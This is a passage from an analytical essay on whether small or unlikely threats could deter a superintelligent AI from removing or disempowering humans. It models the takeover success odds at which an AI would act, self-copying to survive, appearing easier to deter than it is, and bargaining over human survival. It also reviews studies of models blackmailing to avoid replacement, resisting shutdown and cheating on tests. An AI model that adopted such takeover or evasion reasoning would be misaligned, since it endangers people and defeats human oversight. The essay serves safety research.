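
### Harm the AI can't avoid by complying

Suppose humans also impose an unconditional harm *u* every year, perhaps by shutting down some of the AI's computers as a precaution. This harm lowers the value of compliance and defiance equally, so the difference between them is still *g* − *h*.

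The extra harm makes removing the threat more attractive if removal would also stop that harm. Success would then be worth *g* + *u* a year. If *u* is 1 and the other numbers are unchanged, the patient AI needs a 62.5 per cent chance of success, down from 83 per cent.

Punishing a failed attempt for ever also removes the AI's reason to leave humans alone afterwards. In the model, an AI that has tried and failed does leave them alone, but if the harm will continue whatever it does, it might as well take *g* too. An AI that foresees this needs only a 75 per cent chance of success to attempt removal. Humans could restore its reason to comply by ending the punishment after, say, ten years of good behaviour, but failure would then do the AI so little harm that a 58 per cent chance would be enough.

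### Sparing humans and obeying them

The size of *g* depends on what humans demand. "Spare humans" requires the AI to leave people alive, with enough to live on. "Obey humans" and "do not expand" require it to give up control of its own future. An AI might consider the first demand a minor sacrifice and the other two intolerable.

Most claims about how little an AI would lose by leaving us alone concern the first demand. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expects to spread through space would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach because of that delay. The notes are low-effort and very speculative by their own description, so we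 should treat the figure as a rough order of magnitude.

The Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the planet in daylight and still capture almost all of the Sun's output.

An AI could keep humans alive without preserving the Earth. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a slight reason to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running them as software might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving the Earth would take more than keeping people alive in shelters, though still probably less than a billionth. A threat meant only to secure human survival might therefore succeed and still leave humanity living in a shelter.

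The resources needed to spare humans can stay roughly fixed while the AI grows, since eight billion people need about the same amount of food whether it controls one planet or a thousand. They then become a smaller share of what the AI has. But the more the AI could otherwise have reached, the more it loses by obeying "do not expand". If it could use all the Sun's light, a demand that it use only what reaches the Earth would deny it more than 99.9999999 per cent of that energy, and a small harm could never outweigh that loss. The loss from "obey humans" is harder to estimate because it depends on the orders, but it includes every project that people might veto.

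*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, describes how humanity could survive but permanently lose control of the wider future. AIs with a strong enough advantage over humanity could use few resources to ensure its survival and let it flourish as far as those resources allowed. The post makes this depend on the AIs caring somewhat about humanity. A small threat might produce the same limited outcome without that care, but it could not put humans back in charge.

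The claim that an AI would lose little by sparing humans also assumes that the AI is patient. In the model, an AI that delays a constant stream of gains by one period loses a fraction 1 − *d* of its whole future. If *d* is 0.99 per month, a month's delay loses it 1 per cent, which is ten million times a billionth. Redwood Research accordingly makes an exception for AIs that lose more than a millionth of what they value through a month's delay. But an AI patient enough to lose only a billionth of its future by sparing humans would also give little weight to the one-off loss from removing them. The two assumptions that defenders would most like to make, that the AI loses almost nothing by sparing humans and too much by removing them, are therefore hard to hold together.

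Another exception is an industrial race between several AIs, where one that stops to protect humans may lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. A third is that an AI may neglect a goal it cares about only slightly. People and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny, easy goals unrelated to their other work, because even a trivial task takes some attention. Redwood Research thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive would likewise never get round to doing so. A threat of a few billionths could fail for the same reason, because the AI might not bother to work out that the harm is large enough to change its choice.

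### What humans could claim in a settlement

The case for expecting AIs to settle with humans relies on the same comparison. Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, made this case in a 2024 discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argued that war is usually more expensive and riskier than trade, so rational parties that can communicate should prefer to make a deal, even if they share no values. Standard economic models treat strangers as indifferent to one another, yet do not predict that they will normally fight. Barnett sees no reason why these models should fail when one party is an AI.

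He argues that an AI could easily defeat people but would gain almost nothing by killing them, because they would pose so little threat. He compares it to a billionaire, who has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power. An AI could grow far richer than humans by selling its labour. It would also have its own reason to respect their property, because if the strong could take the property of the weak, a newer generation of AIs might later take its property too.

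This argument relies on most wealth coming from people's work, which is true today but could change with AI. An invader that killed a neighbouring country's population now would destroy most of what made the country valuable. Once machines can do the work, the value lies in land, minerals and energy, which a conqueror can seize undamaged. One critic of the trade argument imagines the United States annexing Mexico in such a world, killing the inhabitants, and replacing them with copies of its own AIs. The United States would keep the benefits of trade and gain the land. Barnett answers a similar objection by saying that humans could live on capital or something like pensions, under laws that AIs wanted to preserve for their own benefit. That depends on the AIs finding it difficult to rewrite the laws to protect only themselves.

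Even if a settlement is better for both sides than war, it may give humans very little. According to *freeing thucydides*, an essay on competition between states, even a country almost certain to win a war would prefer some negotiated settlement. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a fight and *c* its cost of fighting, both as shares of everything at stake. Fighting is worth *p* − *c* to the AI, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. Humans can therefore get at most 1 − *p* + *c*.

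*Agenda*, a plan for making trade with partly misaligned AIs possible, gives an example in which an AI that is almost sure it could take over demands 99.9 per cent of the reachable universe and offers humans the remaining 0.1 per cent. If its chance of winning is 99.9 per cent and fighting would destroy nothing, 0.1 per cent is the most that humans can get. A threat to destroy 0.2 per cent of the universe would raise that limit to 0.3 per cent. In a negotiation, a small threat only adds its own size to *c* and increases what humans can claim by the same amount.

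Both sides also have to agree roughly on who would win. In his exchange with Barnett, Wei Dai imagines an AI that thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning and humans who think they have a 50 per cent chance. Ignoring losses from war, the AI will concede at most 1 per cent of what is at stake, and the humans will accept no less than 50 per cent. A deal is possible only if their combined losses from war would be at least 49 per cent of what is at stake. Small harms can't close that gap. Even a deal that both sides want can break down later, and according to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper on bargaining between people and AIs, this kind of commitment problem is especially likely.

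A critic who replied to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that negotiation may be the best course for everyone, but argues that an AI would never give humans more than it would lose by exterminating them. Barnett had suggested that people could live well on 0.01 per cent of all resources. The critic replies that this share may be plenty once an AI has spread across galaxies, but the bargaining would happen while the AI was still mostly on Earth, where people need a far larger share.

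The critic calculates that housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, at 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5 per cent of the world's land. The correct figure is a little over 4 per cent, because eight billion people would need about 6 million square kilometres, though that is more than 5 per cent of habitable land. Farming currently takes 34 per cent of all land and 44 per cent of habitable land. More efficient farming could reduce these shares, but the critic expects that to take many years. People also use nearly all the raw materials the world produces.

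Fighting might take far fewer of the AI's resources. The critic thinks the AI could kill people through disease or by destroying food supplies, and that this would take much less than supporting them, even if they resisted. Humans would then have to threaten to destroy resources. Once the AI was too widely distributed to switch off, the critic doubts that all the world's nuclear weapons could destroy enough to make supporting people the better choice for the AI. A settlement might therefore leave most people worse off than they are now, or support only a fraction of them.

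These figures are consistent with Redwood Research's figure of a billionth because they are shares of different totals. Eight billion people need a large part of the Earth but a negligible part of a galaxy. The critic argues that early resources matter most to an AI that wants to expand, because every delay reduces what it can eventually reach, but doesn't estimate the size of that loss. Redwood estimates a delay of less than a month, which suggests that a patient AI would lose very little.

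We can also compare the threat with the burden of looking after humans by how long each would delay the AI. If looking after humans would set the AI back by a month, the threat has to set it back by more than a month. Widespread sabotage could plausibly do that to an AI that still depends on power stations and chip factories on Earth, even if the sabotage destroyed much less than humans consume. I think this is the strongest case for a small physical threat, but such a threat does not help much against an AI that already has factories off Earth.

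### Tiny probabilities

Some of the proposals threaten an enormous but unlikely harm instead of a small, certain one. An AI that weighs expected losses multiplies the size of the harm by its probability and compares the result with what it would lose by sparing humans. The implanted-switch proposal includes enough figures to make this comparison for two of the threats.

For the message to aliens, the proposer supposes that a rival superintelligence exists somewhere with probability 10⁻⁸, and that it would act on the message with probability 10⁻⁹. The chance that both are true is 10⁻¹⁷. In the same post, the proposer estimates that giving every living human a utopia would take 10⁻¹¹ of the AI's plans for space. By these figures, the AI should ignore the threat, because even if the aliens would destroy everything it would ever have, its expected loss would be a million times smaller than what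 it would give up to keep humans happy.

The AI has to weigh the risk from the threat against the resources it would give up by sparing humans, so a risk above zero is not necessarily enough to change its choice. Under other estimates of those resources, the threat is still too small, by a factor of 100 million if sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources and by a factor of 100,000 if it takes a trillionth. A delay weakens the threat further. If the attack could not come for 1,000 years and the AI had an annual discount factor of 0.99, only about 0.004 per cent of the value of its future would come after that point.

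The threat of divine punishment is a much stronger deterrent. The proposer puts the chance that a god exists who cares about humans at 0.0001 per cent, or 10⁻⁶. If such a god would take everything from an AI that mistreated humans, the AI's expected loss is 100,000 times what the proposer estimates it would give up for human welfare. The expected loss is still 1,000 times what the AI would give up if sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources. The punishment therefore doesn't have to be infinite to deter the AI.

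The objection about a god with the opposite preferences still applies. On the proposer's figures, the threat works only if that god is at least 0.001 per cent less likely than the one who favours humans. If the opposite god is more likely by the same margin, the AI has equally good reason to harm people.

People disagree about whether a rational agent should act on such small probabilities. One side says that it should multiply each outcome's probability by its value and compare the totals, however small the probabilities are. An agent that ignores every risk below some limit will miss how small risks add up. If an AI has a million machines, each with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding today, it should expect about one explosion, so it would be foolish to dismiss the risks one by one. The limit is also arbitrary, since an agent can push almost any risk below it by dividing the risk into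 more specific possibilities.

The other side replies that an agent that always multiplies the size of a harm by its probability is easy to exploit. Anyone could tell it that a god demands its computers and describe a punishment large enough to outweigh any doubt. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate a choice. An AI might avoid it by disregarding very small probabilities, or by having goals that limit how bad any outcome can be. Such a limit would protect the AI from threats of infinite punishment, but not from the proposer's god, who only has to take everything the AI has. If the AI disregarded anything less likely than one in 100,000, it would ignore both the god and the aliens.

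The calculation about aliens is also less reliable than it looks. If the AI allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the estimate of 10⁻¹⁷ was badly wrong and the true figure was one in 100,000, that possibility alone would add 10⁻¹¹ to the expected loss, which equals the stated loss from providing for human welfare. When the estimates are this small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter more than the estimate itself. Someone defending the alien threat could use this argument to support it, but so could someone proposing a threat that would push the AI toward the opposite choice.

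The dispute matters less for the promise to simulate a rogue AI, because that promise can work with probabilities of a few per cent or a tenth of a per cent. A cautious agent could take such probabilities seriously without being a fanatic.

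## What the AI must want and be able to lose

A harm of 2 a year outweighs a gain of 1 only if the AI minds the harm. Destroying a building full of computers might not matter to an AI that had copies of everything in it, or that cared about something else. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh losses and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working once it can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any government at perceiving threats and weighing losses, but it is less clear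 that humans could still inflict a loss that it minded.

### Something humans can reach

Most of the physical proposals threaten power supplies and hardware, because AIs with very different goals would all need both. Even an AI that wants to explore distant galaxies loses time if people wreck its launch sites on Earth. But once it has launched probes that can build everything else they need, nothing people do on Earth will make much difference to it.

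An AI may also mind losses that its designers never considered. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, but they had seen the beginning too often to find anything new there. Someone who wanted to threaten these agents would have needed to know that they avoided repetition.

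Relying on small threats also means assuming that the AI has no particular interest in people. An AI that wants to prove theorems gives up very little by leaving people alone. If it wanted to keep every human face smiling, or wanted humans dead as an end in itself, leaving them alone would mean giving up nearly everything it wanted. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect conflict to come from AIs pursuing other goals, and do not base their scenarios on malice of that kind. But developers train AIs on human writing and human approval, so a distorted goal about people seems at least as likely as one about theorems.

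### Copies and backups

Killing a person ends everything that person might have done, but an AI can survive the loss of one copy because it can run in many places at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI can copy itself as often as the available computers allow. Suppose humans have a 90 per cent chance of destroying each site that holds a copy, and that success at one site doesn't affect the others. They would destroy every copy about 35 per cent of the time with ten sites, but only about 0.003 per cent of the time with a hundred, so a threat to wipe out the AI would then be barely credible.

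Copying weakens a threat of limited damage less than a threat to destroy the AI, because copies protect the AI's existence more than its output, and limited damage only has to reduce its output. However many sites there were, humans would still expect to destroy 90 per cent of them, along with the computers inside. A backup preserves what the AI knows but not the machines it runs on, and keeping spare machines idle also uses resources.

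If the AI can be copied, the effect of a threat also depends on what the AI is trying to preserve. If it only wants theorems proved, it doesn't matter which copy proves them, so deleting one copy is a loss only if fewer theorems get proved. If each copy wants its own run to continue, humans can threaten the copies individually, but a threat to one gives the others no reason to behave.

### Patience and risk

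A persistent harm deters an AI only if the AI cares about later periods, and its discount factor measures how much it does. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to avoid a loss next year, though it also has no reason to begin a takeover that would take a month to benefit it. Bengio and colleagues suggest short planning horizons as one way to stop an AI from forming dangerous plans. A developer who succeeded in this would also remove most of a recurring penalty's deterrent effect.

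Nobody knows how patient a superintelligence would be, and tests of current models provide little evidence. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure human impatience. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $54 now or $55 in 117 days. Telling a model that it was under pressure made its measured impatience 2.8 times as high in a fresh conversation, and 12.6 times as high when the same sentence followed an earlier round of answers. Ozer and Nti conclude that the answers reflected cues in the conversation, not a stable trait. The money was also imaginary, so the answers may be a poor guide to how a model would treat a loss that affected its own work.

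The AI's attitude to risk matters when the harm is uncertain. Suppose an AI controls 100 star systems and humans hold two more. It might value every system equally. Or it might already have nearly everything it wants, and value each of its first 90 systems at 1 and each further system at 0.1. In either case, it can leave humans alone or take their two systems and risk punishment. The table shows the average value of each choice in both cases.

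| Choice | AI that wants as much as possible | AI whose wants are nearly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Leave humans alone | 100 | 91 |
| Take their systems, with a 1% chance of ending up with only 50 | 101.48 | 90.79 |
| Take their systems, with a 30% chance of ending up with only 97 | 100.5 | 91.05 |

A 1 per cent chance of losing half its systems deters the nearly satisfied AI but not the other one. The two extra systems are worth only 0.2 to the nearly satisfied AI, while the loss would include systems it values highly. When the punishment is small, such as losing three systems out of 100, both AIs take the humans' systems. The nearly satisfied AI hardly values the three systems it would lose or the two it would gain. An AI's dislike of risk therefore makes large, unlikely threats more effective but barely affects small ones.

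An AI that wanted only 90 systems would be even harder to deter with a small harm. It would have nothing to gain from the humans' systems, but it might want to be certain of keeping its own 90. If it thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans would take everything from it, getting rid of them would be worth 0.09 of a system. Losing three of its ten spare systems would not matter to it, so a threat to destroy them would not outweigh even that small gain.

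### An AI that wants to be shut down

Many threats also assume that the AI wants to keep running. Conitzer considers building one whose main goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to help people, an idea similar to one discussed by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. Engineers would put the AI in a weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between them. They would design the weak enclosure so that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and press the switch. For example, an AI that became able to reach the open internet could shut itself down by visiting a particular web page. An AI without dangerous abilities could not get out, so it would do useful work instead, perhaps because its operators had promised to switch it off afterwards.

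Threatening to shut down an AI that wants to stop running would give it a reason to attack. The switches implanted in people could be even worse. If killing the carriers would set off explosions that destroyed the AI's computers, killing them might be its quickest way to stop running. Humans could instead threaten to keep it running, and Conitzer proposes a mild form of that leverage, offering shutdown as a reward for good work. But they would have to know what the AI wanted before choosing the threat.

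An AI that wants to be shut down can still be dangerous. Conitzer worries that it might blow up the world to make sure it stops, or create other AIs to check that it stays off. He sketches an argument that people following his plan would never build a dangerous AI, but it needs four assumptions, which he calls strong. Before each dangerous ability appears, a weaker ability must let the AI open the inner enclosure, people must test an AI at that intermediate level, the AI must press the switch at once, and people must then stop building stronger ones. The last assumption is the hardest for people to meet, since a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the enclosure.

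### Refusing to give in

Even an AI that minds a threatened harm might refuse to yield. Suppose people gain 100 if the AI obeys a threat and lose 5 if they have to carry it out. The threat is worth making if they think the AI is more than about 5 per cent likely to obey. If they are sure it will refuse, they can only lose by making the threat. An AI with a reputation for never yielding could therefore receive fewer threats than one that obeyed whenever obeying was less bad for it than the threatened harm.

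Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI, gives an AI a reason to refuse a threat even if it then suffers a harm that it could have avoided. The theory tells an agent to decide in the way that leads to the best results, given that others may predict its decisions or reason as it does. In Conitzer's example, a shutdown-seeking AI that cares only about its own shutdown might help similar AIs to shut down, because if they reason in the same way, they will help it too. An AI that follows the theory would refuse threats because people who can predict its refusal have no reason to threaten it.

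Small threats are particularly easy to refuse. The AI might accept a minor loss to protect its reputation, much as a shop may spend more on prosecuting a thief than the stolen goods were worth. With a gain of 1 a year from defiance and a harm of 2, refusing to obey humans leaves the AI 1 a year worse off than obeying them. But if obeying would encourage two other parties, perhaps rival AIs, to make demands that also take 1 a year each, giving in to all three would leave it 2 a year worse off than obeying only the humans. The AI would then lose less by refusing from the start.

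The main objection to a policy of refusing to yield to threats is that it only works against people who can predict it. Humans might install a device to carry out the threat before the AI exists, without knowing whether the AI will yield. If they would have built the device anyway, the AI gains nothing by refusing and suffers the harm. Humans could also choose not to find out how the AI makes decisions, so that its policy could not influence theirs. The AI could still refuse, hoping that other people will predict its refusal next time. If neither side backs down, the harm happens and both lose.

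The AI also has to decide what counts as a threat. On Carlsmith's narrow definition, a power station that fails because its engineers are dead is not a threat, since nobody arranged the failure to influence the AI. An AI that never yielded to threats would still have reason to keep the engineers alive, just as it would to keep its machines out of a flood. Dependence on human labour would therefore restrain such an AI better than the implanted switches would.

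### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflicts involving AI could cause great suffering, has explored another defence, called surrogate goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems might give itself an additional goal, such as making sure nobody paints a particular rock blue. It would respond to a threat to paint the rock exactly as it would have responded to a threat against one of its data centres, so humans could threaten the rock instead and expect the same obedience. If they carried out the threat, the AI would still prove as many theorems as before.

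Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a broader class of arrangements that they call safe Pareto improvements. These change how the parties bargain so that everyone does at least as well as they would have under the original bargaining, whatever its outcome. The rock could qualify if the AI gave in just as often as before. Humans would get the same obedience, and the AI would lose less whenever bargaining failed. A genuine surrogate would also make a dead man's switch much less dangerous, because a false alarm would set off a paintbrush instead of a bomb.

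Humans would have to believe that the AI would treat a threat to the rock like a threat to a data centre. By design, the AI doesn't care about the rock for its own sake, so it would be tempted to ignore the threat when it came. People who suspected this would keep threatening the data centre. To be convinced, they would need a way to inspect the AI's decision-making and make sure that it couldn't change afterwards, which would be hard with a superintelligence. The AI would also have reason to worry that people might threaten it far more often, because threatening a rock takes so little effort. It could choose a surrogate that was as hard to attack as a data centre, but humans would then gain less by accepting the substitute.

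### Experiments on stipulated penalties

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues tested whether current language models weigh penalties at all. In their game, a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told the model to maximise points, but also that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", so avoiding the pain meant giving up one point. They tried ten pain intensities on a numerical scale and eight on a verbal one, and ran each version 50 times on each of nine models. Without the pain penalty, every model chose 3 every time.

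On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ behaved roughly as a deterrent requires. They mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided 3 above some threshold. GPT-4o mini showed a similar switch only when the game offered pleasure for choosing 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, which looks more like a fixed rule than a trade-off. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain this. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, so it may have misunderstood the verbal scale.

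As far as anyone knows, the models felt no pain after any of these choices. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent how pain motivates people without itself being motivated by pain. But the game shows that some models could weigh a stated penalty against a goal.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences that an AI might mind: less computing power, restrictions on its abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. They also offered free time as a reward for choosing 2. They tested eight models with each of these six incentives, collecting 50 answers at each of eleven intensities. They found no sign of a trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and incentive, and judged only five to be coherent. This is poor evidence for a general fear of shutdown that humans could exploit, although the models may not have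 treated deletion in a number game as a real threat.

More recent work looks inside the models. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reuses Keeling's pain and pleasure prompts to trace how a model makes its choice. *The Pain Axis* (2026) goes beyond verbal penalties by changing the internal activity of three Qwen 2.5 models in a direction that produces expressions of pain. The models then make choices that require a sacrifice, and the experiment compares real relief with fake relief. According to its subtitle, language models represent harm to themselves and "act on it". The researchers had first trained the models to stop replying that, as AIs, they don't feel pain, so the public versions might behave differently. People could use this method as a threat only if they still had access to the AI's internal workings, which an escaped superintelligence would probably deny them.

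Threats in a model's instructions seem to have weak effects. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Mistral model scored an average of 4.99 on its tasks under a threat of punishment and 5.11 without one. Before the tasks, it had rated its own motivation at 86 with the threat and 81 without it. A model's claims about its motivation are therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a threat.

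Ozer and Nti found a larger gap between words and conduct. They gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so that a model could pass every test only by cheating. In some episodes they threatened the model with shutdown, and in some they warned it that a human auditor would review every change. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65 to 86 per cent of episodes. Neither the threat nor the warning had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Two more models, tested later, cheated in 69 and 100 per cent of episodes. In a further test of 280 episodes, the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, and no model cheated. Clearer instructions apparently did more to prevent cheating than threats did, which is consistent with the older finding that deterrence depends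 on saying exactly what is forbidden.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models that faced replacement in a simulated workplace sometimes took harmful action, including blackmail, against the people involved. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review these tests, which they say covered 16 models, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They point out that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Some models also reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than about their own survival.

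In these tests, the model faced something closer to an unconditional harm than a deterrent threat. It was going to be replaced unless it interfered, so good behaviour would not have saved it. The results therefore don't show that conditional threats fail, but they fit the prediction that an agent with no safe way to comply will look for a way to remove the danger.

A model's preference for staying in place also varies with the circumstances. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far models judge inconsistently to favour their own survival when they consider a replacement. Most of the models tested showed a substantial bias, most strongly when the replacement was only slightly better. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models had the lowest rate, 3.5 per cent, which suggests that training can reduce the bias without making a model less capable.

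Most models stop when someone with authority tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check whether each request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of the time on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, rising to 47.5 per cent in a separate run where models could not check the requests.

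The models mostly explained that they had continued because they doubted the request or wanted to finish the task. One took the shutdown request as a reason to hurry. After a warning that its computing budget was nearly exhausted, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These models seem to have more at stake in the task than in their own existence, so a threat to undo their work might influence them more than a threat to switch them off. But Biyani and colleagues caution that the models' stated reasons may not be their underlying ones.

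This evidence is a weak basis for conclusions about a superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of human control and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The self-preservation tests put models in sudden crises and did not look for slower strategies, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities. The reviewers considered only systems available up to mid-2025 and warn that more capable ones may behave differently. Today's models may ignore a threat because they do not understand what they could lose, or obey because they have no means of removing the threat.

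A better experiment would let a model comply with a conditional penalty, defy it, or try to disable it, and would vary the chance that disabling it works. Suppose the model scored 0 points for complying, 1 for disabling the penalty, and -2 for trying to disable it and failing. A model that maximised its average score would try to disable the penalty once the chance of success passed two thirds, and researchers could check whether its behaviour changed near that threshold. But a capable AI that recognised the test would have a reason to appear easier to deter than it was, because people who trusted a weak threat would not look for a stronger one.

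## Whether the threat would be believed and the bargain kept

An AI that wants to avoid a harm may still ignore a threat to inflict it. Suppose people threaten to cut the power to a region full of data centres if the AI seizes their farmland. The same lines supply hospitals and water pumps, so cutting the power would kill people without bringing the farmland back. If the AI expects that people would therefore leave the power on, the threat gives it no reason to hold back, however well the switch works.

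### Threats that hurt both sides

A small threat is easier to believe than a large one if it also does little damage to the people who make it. Suppose that carrying out a threat once would convince the AI that people mean what they say, sparing them 8 units of harm in later disputes. If carrying it out does them 5 units of harm, they have a reason to go ahead, and the AI has a reason to expect it. If it does them 50, they are bluffing. A threat that is small for the AI can still be far too harmful for people to carry out, because an action that barely matters to a superintelligence could ruin a city.

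Persistent harm is also hard to threaten credibly, because people have to decide every year to keep inflicting it. An AI could defy the threat, sit through the first few years of blackouts, and expect voters to lose patience first.

An automatic trigger removes the risk that a person will lose patience. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, want people to be able to shut down a superintelligence on any device in the world, and expect that ability to deter it from attacking. They consider the objections that the AI could kill whoever holds the switch (which they attribute to Elon Musk) and that it could bribe people to sabotage the switch (which they attribute to the AI researcher Hugo de Garis). In response, they propose adding dead man's switches that act when no humans are left or when someone tampers with them. They would also let the AI keep backups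 in special storage. Because a shutdown would then not have to be final, the AI would have less to lose from one and less reason to fight over the switches.

The plan would be hard to engineer. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a superintelligence could alter any software, so the safeguards would have to be in hardware it couldn't reach, and people would need encryption it couldn't break.

### Accidents, false alarms and extortion

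A device that stays armed forever will probably go off by mistake at some point. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each year, it is nearly 10 per cent.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an AI that sometimes suffers the harm while complying loses less by defying. Let *m* be the chance that the device acts in a year when the AI defies the threat, and *f* the chance that it acts by mistake in a year when the AI complies. If *g* is the AI's yearly gain from defiance and *h* the yearly harm, the threat works only if

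(*m* − *f*) · *h* > *g*

If an AI gains 1 by defying and loses 2 when the device acts, deterrence requires the device to be more than 50 percentage points more likely to act against a defiant AI than against a compliant one. A fairly accurate device would meet that requirement. The damage accidents would do to people is therefore a more serious objection than their effect on deterrence.

Making the device wait until two independent sensors agree involves the same trade-off as requiring several people to use a kill switch together. If each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of years, both will do so in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. But if each detects a real attack 90 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 81 per cent of the time.

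People would also want a way to cancel the punishment after a false alarm, but an AI that had really attacked could then force a prisoner to cancel it. If nobody can cancel it, this can't happen, but people also couldn't stop a punishment triggered by mistake.

A criminal gang or a hostile government might capture the trigger and use it to make demands of the AI, and of everyone who depended on the same power stations. A rival AI might not need to capture it. It could kill enough people to set the device off and leave evidence against the first AI, so that the device punished the first AI for killings it did not commit.

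### A deal that both sides should prefer to war

War is puzzling if both sides are rational, because it destroys things they could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon addressed this puzzle in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). According to the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he gave two main reasons why rational states fight. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. Second, the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

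In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this bargaining model to AI with an example in which an AI and humanity are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. The winner takes the remaining 80 per cent, so each side can expect 40 per cent. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

In general, let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *w* the share that fighting would waste. The AI expects *p*(1 − *w*) from war and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). These add up to 1 − *w*, which leaves *w* for the two sides to bargain over.

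A superintelligence might lose very little by fighting, which would leave almost no room for a deal. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its analysis to AIs of roughly human ability for this reason. It compares conflict with a much stronger AI to people treading on ant-hills, where the stronger side loses so little that models of bargaining no longer apply.

With a permanent threat in place, the AI would always lose something by fighting. This would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting by about as much as the threat would destroy.

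### What neither side can measure

A small threat could make a deal possible if the two sides disagreed slightly about their chances of winning, but not if they disagreed as widely as Wei Dai imagined. Suppose the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and humans think they have a 60 per cent chance. The AI expects 56 per cent of the total from war and humans expect 48. These add up to 104 per cent, so no division satisfies both. A threat to destroy a further 6 per cent if the AI won would lower its demand to just under 52, which makes a deal barely possible.

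Goldstein thinks wide disagreement about the chances of winning a war is likely. People measure AI abilities mostly with tests, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Two countries with a disputed border have often fought over it before, but humans and AIs have no such history. They might fight over access to data or control of the internet, with weapons that affect them very differently, such as biological weapons, which are useless against software. AIs may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to predict how that speed would affect their chances.

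Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone need not cause a war, since both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. But he expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to treat their own victory as certain.

The AI's reasoning is hard to read as well. Its strategies come from training, not from code that developers write line by line, and they may change in unfamiliar situations. If the AI claims it could survive any retaliation, people can't easily tell whether it is bluffing. Nor can they tell whether an AI that has behaved well for ten years fears the threat or is still working out how to remove it.

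People also have reason to hide things, such as the location of their devices. Better communication would not necessarily solve this. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) find in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. Even with enforceable contracts, a side's best strategy may include a calculated risk of war. A government might therefore demand more than it was sure an AI would concede, knowing that this would sometimes lead to war.

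Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, war games that involve AIs, more research into how AI systems work internally, and AIs that analyse evidence more like people do. These measures are sensible while developers still have access to the AI, but they would be much harder to use on one that had escaped.

### When one side is getting stronger

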